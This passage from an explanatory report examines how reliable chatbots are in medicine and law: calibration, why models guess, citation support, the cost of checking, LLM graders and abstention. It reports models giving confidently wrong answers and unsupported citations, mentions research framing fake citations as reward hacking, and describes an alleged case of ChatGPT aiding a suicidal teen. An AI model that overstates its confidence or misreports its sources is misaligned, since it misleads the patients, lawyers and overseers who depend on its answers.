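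This is a published case report by doctors who treated the patient. A lawsuit is weaker evidence at first, because a complaint gives only one side's account. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped him plan his death. OpenAI denied responsibility. The allegations are serious, but they concern long conversations with a teenager in crisis. Even if a court accepts them, they would be little evidence of how often chatbots answer medical questions wrongly.

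A false citation stays in the court file, where the opposing lawyer has a reason to look it up, and the judge may then explain in writing what went wrong. Medicine has no obvious equivalent of that lawyer. If a chatbot wrongly tells someone to stay at home, the only record may be on that person's phone. The doctor who treats them later may never hear about it, or may be unable to tell whether earlier treatment would have helped. The small number of published cases is therefore not evidence that harm is rare. People who went to hospital in time because of a chatbot are just as unlikely to appear in a medical journal. To find out how often chatbots help or harm people at home, researchers would have to follow a known number of users and record what happened to them, as the Kenyan trial did with patients in clinics.

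## Why a confident answer is hard to check

People who ask a chatbot about a rash or an eviction notice cannot tell from an average error rate whether the answer they got is right. They can judge it by how confident it sounds or by the sources it cites, but neither is reliable, and a proper check may take longer than they are willing to spend. Researchers have more time and expertise, but they have to decide what counts as correct, grade thousands of answers and publish before the product changes.

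### What calibration measures

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a chatbot says it is 90% sure of each of 100 answers. It is well calibrated if 90 are right, and overconfident by 15 percentage points if only 75 are.

Models state different levels of confidence for different answers, so researchers sort the answers into groups by stated confidence. They find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

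calibration error = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − confidence|

If a chatbot gets 54 of 60 answers right (90%) when it states 95% confidence, and 24 of 40 right (60%) when it states 70% confidence, it is overconfident by 5 percentage points in the first group and 10 in the second. Its calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by each group's share of the answers: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 percentage points.

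*CALIBER* (2026) points out that a low calibration error can be misleading. A chatbot that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence has a calibration error of zero, but its users can't tell which 10% of its answers are wrong. To help them, it would have to state higher confidence when it is right than when it is wrong, and researchers measure this ability separately.

### Stated confidence in medicine and law

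In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six models 2,000 multiple-choice medical questions each and asked them to rate their certainty in every answer from 0 to 100. The average calibration error was 6.0 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.3 for GPT-5 and 12.7 for GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 had the second-highest accuracy, at 90.4%, but ranked fifth for calibration because it was overconfident.

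The calibration error also depended on the subject. Averaged over the six models, it was 4.1 points for questions about skin and 14.1 points for social and preventive medicine. Someone who finds a model's confidence trustworthy on one subject therefore can't assume the same of another. A model that is right more often than its stated confidence implies also has a calibration error, so a ten-point error does not by itself mean a confidently wrong recommendation in at least one decision in ten, although Boie and colleagues say it does.

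Studies disagree about whether a model's confidence helps identify wrong answers. *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* found no significant link between confidence and accuracy for ChatGPT-5. *A comparative study of four large language models in treatment decision-making* found a strong link for GPT-5 on hip treatment, while DeepSeek-R1 sometimes gave wrong conclusions with high confidence. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, which tested older models, found a correlation close to zero. It also found that 88.4% of the worst errors came with high confidence, though that figure means little by itself, since a model that is always confident will also be confident when it is wrong.

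*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found a strong relationship between models' confidence and their accuracy across several sets of general questions, but the models tended to be overconfident on logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test.

John, Singh and Panachakel wrote 60 cases on Indian contract law for *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) and tested three consumer products on them in early 2026. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, gave a wrong verdict with a confidence of at least 9 out of 10 in four cases (6.7%), Perplexity in nine (15.0%) and Meta AI in 19 (31.7%). The instructions probably raised these figures, because they told each product to answer as a senior judge and give a definitive verdict, but people who want legal advice often press for a definite answer too.

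Most users never see a confidence score, so they have to judge how certain an answer is from its wording. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that about 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers to exam questions were wrong. Products also differ in how often they mention their limits. Pu and colleagues looked for sentences in which ChatGPT used "I can't" or "I cannot" to limit its own role. These sentences appeared in about 25% of GPT-5.4's answers on the ChatGPT website with web search on, but in fewer than 1% of answers from ChatGPT Health, which ran GPT-5.3.

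Asking a chatbot whether it is sure is a weak check. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own than when it was presented as the user's. The models gave some wrong answers almost no chance of being right when they were attributed to the user, but up to 60% when they were attributed to the model. Pasting an answer into a new conversation as someone else's suggestion may work better, though the second opinion can also be wrong.

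### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess because tests reward guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

Suppose two models can each correctly answer 70 of 100 questions, and a guess on any of the other 30 has a 20% chance of being right. The first model guesses on all 30 and scores 76, with 24 wrong answers. The second outputs "I don't know" for all 30 and scores 70, with none wrong. The first ranks higher, although most patients and lawyers would be better off with the second. If the test deducted a point for each wrong answer, the first would score 52 and the second would still score 70. In general, if the penalty for a wrong answer is *k* points, guessing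 raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *k*/(1 + *k*), which is 50% for a one-point penalty and 75% for a three-point penalty.

Kalai and colleagues also explain why models make such errors. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, they expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A model could make the same kind of error about a filing rule in a small local court.

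OpenAI's *why language models hallucinate* concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can decline to answer when uncertain. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield doubts that companies will want this. "Fixing hallucinations would kill the product," he said, according to a Science report quoted in Slashdot's *AI hallucinates because it's trained to fake answers it doesn't know*. Users who often see "I don't know" may switch to a rival that always answers.

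Better benchmarks might not be enough either. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) agrees that the main benchmarks reward guessing, but adds that developers also train models on the preferences of human raters, who often favour confident answers over hedged ones. Three of the four researchers who argued that benchmarks reward guessing worked at OpenAI, which can penalise wrong answers in its own training without waiting for others to change the benchmarks.

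Kalai and colleagues also do not measure how much of the problem comes from the incentive and how much from missing knowledge. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes an experiment to separate the two by comparing questions about obscure but real material with questions that have no answer. Of the medical tests, their argument fits MedQA, which gives no credit for admitting ignorance, better than HealthBench, which subtracts points for harmful content and can reward a model for asking for more information.

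### Whether the sources support the answer

*When fluency outpaces provenance* lists three things a user still has to check when an answer includes a link: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is good enough for the user's purpose. The article cites SourceCheckup, a 2025 study of medical answers, which found that sources did not always fully support the answers, even when the links were valid and the model used retrieval.

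*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) tested 3,474 of the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results, all on medical questions. Software compared 12,175 statements with the pages they cited and found only 47.1% supported. Another 4,996 factual statements had no citation. Readers who followed the links would therefore often have failed to find the evidence. This does not mean that half of the statements were false, because an unsupported statement can still be true and the software will have made some mistakes.

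The number of links in an answer is not much help in judging its accuracy either. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found no significant relationship between how often six models cited sources and how accurately they answered questions about the news. GPT-5 had the second-highest citation rate but came fifth for accuracy. With only six models, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

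A reader could check every citation in a chatbot's medical answer, find nothing wrong, and still not know about most of the relevant research. *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026) compared the studies chatbots cited with those in Cochrane reviews, which try to gather all the good research on a medical question. Completely invented references were fairly rare, but a single answer included on average 39.2% of the studies in the reviews, and all the answers together included 74.2%.

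A database of court cases involving AI errors listed 2,203 cases by 19 October 2026. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that in 933 of them, someone had cited a real authority for something it did not support. Finding such an error requires reading the cited case.

### What a check costs

Checking an answer pays, on average, when

*p* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance of a serious error, *L* is the loss if nobody catches it and *c* is the cost of the check. Suppose a lawyer needs 20 minutes to read the cases an answer cites, and an undetected error would cost 40 hours of extra work. These numbers are only illustrative. The check pays if the chance of a serious error is above 20 minutes divided by 40 hours, or about 0.8%. If the check catches only half of all errors, the break-even rate doubles to about 1.7%.

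Most error rates that researchers have measured in law and medicine are far above 0.8%, although many of those errors would waste less than 40 hours. On these numbers, the head of Westlaw product management was right that lawyers would have to check every answer even if only 1% contained errors.

Users do not know the chance of error for their particular question. A tool could have an average error rate of 0.5%, which is below the break-even rate, but a rate of 0.1% on nine-tenths of questions and 4.1% on the rest. A lawyer who goes by the average will never check. Yet unchecked answers to the riskier questions would lose the lawyer an average of more than an hour and a half each, far more than the 20 minutes a check would take.

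Experience with the tool won't solve this quickly. To be reasonably confident that the average rate of serious errors is below 0.8%, the lawyer would have to spend 120 hours checking about 360 answers and find no serious errors. Few people will do this. Many will instead rely on a run of good answers, and may stop checking while it is still worthwhile.

A survey of 380 Indian law students by John and colleagues suggests that people check citations more after encountering invented ones. Students who had encountered them several times rated how often they checked citations at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who never had. The ratings are self-reported, and careful students may simply find more invented citations. But if experience does explain the difference, people will check less as models improve, and the remaining errors will be more likely to go unnoticed.

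A quicker check saves time but catches less. Primary care doctors interviewed for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* said they relied on their own knowledge, reread the answer and looked at its sources. One said that "you have to use your own gut". Gut feeling may be enough to catch a strange answer, but not a plausible one. Looking at the sources can also fail, because the physicians in the dermatology study often gave up a correct answer when a cited passage seemed to support a wrong one.

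Members of the public may need to see a doctor or lawyer to check an answer properly, which many of them were trying to avoid. People also have less incentive to check an answer when someone else would suffer the loss. A lawyer may skip a check to save 20 minutes when it is the client who risks losing the case.

### When experts dispute the right answer

Researchers need a reference answer to grade a model, and experts do not always agree on one. At Bumrungrad, for example, the panel rejected 15% of the treatments the hospital's doctors had chosen.

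Wrong reference answers matter most when scores are high. If 3% of a test's reference answers are wrong, someone who gets every question right scores 97%. A model that scores 98% must have matched at least a third of the wrong reference answers, perhaps because the test was in its training data. Wrong reference answers also distort measurements of calibration, because a correct answer given with 95% confidence is counted as a confident error. Boie and colleagues suggest that ambiguous reference answers may partly explain the poor results in social and preventive medicine.

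The right answer to a legal question may be that nobody knows yet. In 2018 India changed its rules on when courts can order someone to carry out a contract. Its Supreme Court decided in 2022 that the change did not apply to earlier contracts, but recalled that judgment in late 2024. John and colleagues sensibly argue that a reliable system should say the point is uncertain. But they instructed systems to give a definitive verdict, so a system that gave the best legal answer would have disobeyed them.

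### Language models as graders

Having doctors and lawyers grade answers is expensive, so researchers often use another language model instead. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can detect medical answers that leave out something important for the patient's safety. It compared the verdicts of Llama 3.3, OpenBioLLM and GPT-5 Mini with clinicians' judgements on two sets of answers.

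Researchers measured how often a model would rate a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one. The models scored between 0.49 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, a model would have to flag at least 90% of all the answers for clinicians to review.

Even when a model and a clinician both rated an answer incomplete, their reasons often differed. They identified the same omission in only 24.6% of cases. Their reasons partly overlapped in 45.2% and were entirely different in 30.2%. For an answer about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician identified a missing warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the model identified missing advice on when to stop exercising and seek care. If a company used the model's criticism to improve the answer, the clinician's warning would still be missing.

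The study has a similar weakness, because GPT-5 Mini decided whether the reasons matched. For HealthBench, one of the two sets, GPT-4.1 had also produced the "clinician" scores by applying criteria the clinicians wrote. And a model that identifies a different omission from the clinician may have found a real one. The results are good evidence against letting these models judge completeness without help, but it is easier to decide whether an answer meets a doctor's written criterion, which is what HealthBench's grader normally does.

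### Answers and products that change

Two people who ask a chatbot the same question may get different sources. When Pu and colleagues repeated a question to GPT-5.4 in the same way, only 17% to 18% of the webpages cited across two answers appeared in both, although the medical content varied less. Finding that the sources support one answer is therefore weak evidence about the sources another user will see. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* acknowledges that nobody could reproduce its exact references, but argues that this does not invalidate the rates it measured. This is reasonable if researchers ask enough questions and repeat them, because an average can be stable even when individual answers vary.

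The products also change. Pu and colleagues collected their main results between 1 and 22 April 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the next day. By the time they tested ChatGPT Health in August, GPT-5.4 was no longer available in ChatGPT. Some companies don't disclose which model people are using. John and colleagues used Meta AI through WhatsApp, which did not show the version, so nobody can be sure whether a later test covers the same model.

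A program can rerun a benchmark on a new release in hours, but a trial with patients takes months or years, so the most useful evidence is usually about an older product.

### Letting the system decline to answer

One remedy is a system that says when it can't find a reliable answer. Demir tested this with 5,314 questions in which a model had to identify the holding of an earlier American case, meaning what the court decided. In 1,670 of them, he replaced the correct holding with one from another case, so the right choice was "none of these". He tested ordinary language models and "decision models", which give a probability for each option instead of writing text.

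| System (October 2026) | Chose a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when a right holding was listed |
|---|---|---|
| Jev (decision model) | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.6% | 2.1% |

Most of the language models hardly ever declined to answer, as Kalai and colleagues would expect. Jev chose a wrong holding least often, but it also declined a quarter of the questions it could have answered. Gemini declined almost as often when it should have, and it turned down far fewer questions it could have answered. Demir used fairly cheap models at their lowest reasoning settings, so the best models of late 2026 may do better.

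Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if a decision model called pplx-decider agreed, and sent the rest to a person. Compared with relying on one system, this cut the share of questions with wrong citations from 18.4% to 9.4%, with almost no loss of correct answers. But the share of questions sent to a person even though a correct holding was listed rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

Whether that is worth it depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than a needless review. At ten to one, the highest ratio Demir tried, the best policy for most pairs of systems sent more than half of the questions to a person. In the example where a check takes 20 minutes and a wrong citation loses 40 hours, the ratio is 120 to one, so the lawyer would have to review nearly everything anyway.

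Training can also make a model more cautious. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), a small open model that lost its reward when it made errors made fewer claims in biographies but kept nearly all the correct ones, and its general abilities did not suffer. This is good evidence that caution need not make a model less useful, although a biography is much simpler than medical advice. Prompting alone may not be enough. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested small models on questions about medical images and found that none of the prompting methods it tried consistently improved calibration.

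### Checking claim by claim

Software can divide an answer into separate claims and show the user which ones the sources support. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a prototype for summaries of sworn testimony that can run to hundreds of pages. In the paper's example, a summary says that a life insurance policy was worth $10 million. The cited testimony mentions the $10 million but not life insurance, so the software marks the citation as insufficient and shows the user the passage. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* proposes a similar approach for medical answers.

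The prototype should reduce the work of checking, making it worthwhile even when errors are less common. But Farzi and colleagues did not test whether lawyers found more errors or worked faster with it. The prototype uses a language model to check claims, and the model can miss errors, as the grading software did in the Luxembourg study of legal answers. A lawyer who sees no warning next to a claim may be less likely to read the testimony.

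Omissions are harder to check for. The prototype first lists the facts in the testimony, so it can flag any that the summary omits. That works because the testimony is a fixed document. When a patient describes a headache, there is no complete list of relevant facts to compare the answer with.

### Access for independent testers

Pu and colleagues want regulators to require companies to let researchers run automated tests on the consumer versions of models, as they already can through the developer interface. Their results support this, because the overlap in cited webpages fell to 10.9% when they compared the website with the developer interface. ChatGPT Health also did not switch on for eight of their 50 questions, and all eight concerned someone else's health. A parent who asks about a child may therefore get a different product from the one that researchers tested.

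Access would also let researchers study the effects of a user's earlier conversations and medical records, which most tests leave out. But it would not settle disputed reference answers or make grading cheaper, and using real conversations would raise privacy problems. A legal right to access may not be enough to secure it. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, note that the European Union already requires very large online platforms to give researchers access, but that compliance has fallen well short.

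### Measuring outcomes

Researchers could avoid some of these problems by recording what happens to people who use a model. It is easier to agree on whether a patient recovered or a tenant was evicted than on how good an answer was. DeVerna and colleagues propose that users should have a right to obtain their own health conversations with a chatbot, and that doctors and companies should report harmful ones as they report harmful drug reactions. If such a right had existed, the doctors who treated the man with bromide poisoning might have learned what ChatGPT told him.

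Reports of harm could reveal dangerous patterns, but they would not give an error rate, because they leave out the people who got good advice. Companies would also have little reason to report their own failures. A randomised trial, like the Kenyan one, counts everyone but can easily miss a small effect. By the time a large enough trial finished, the clinics would probably be using a newer model.
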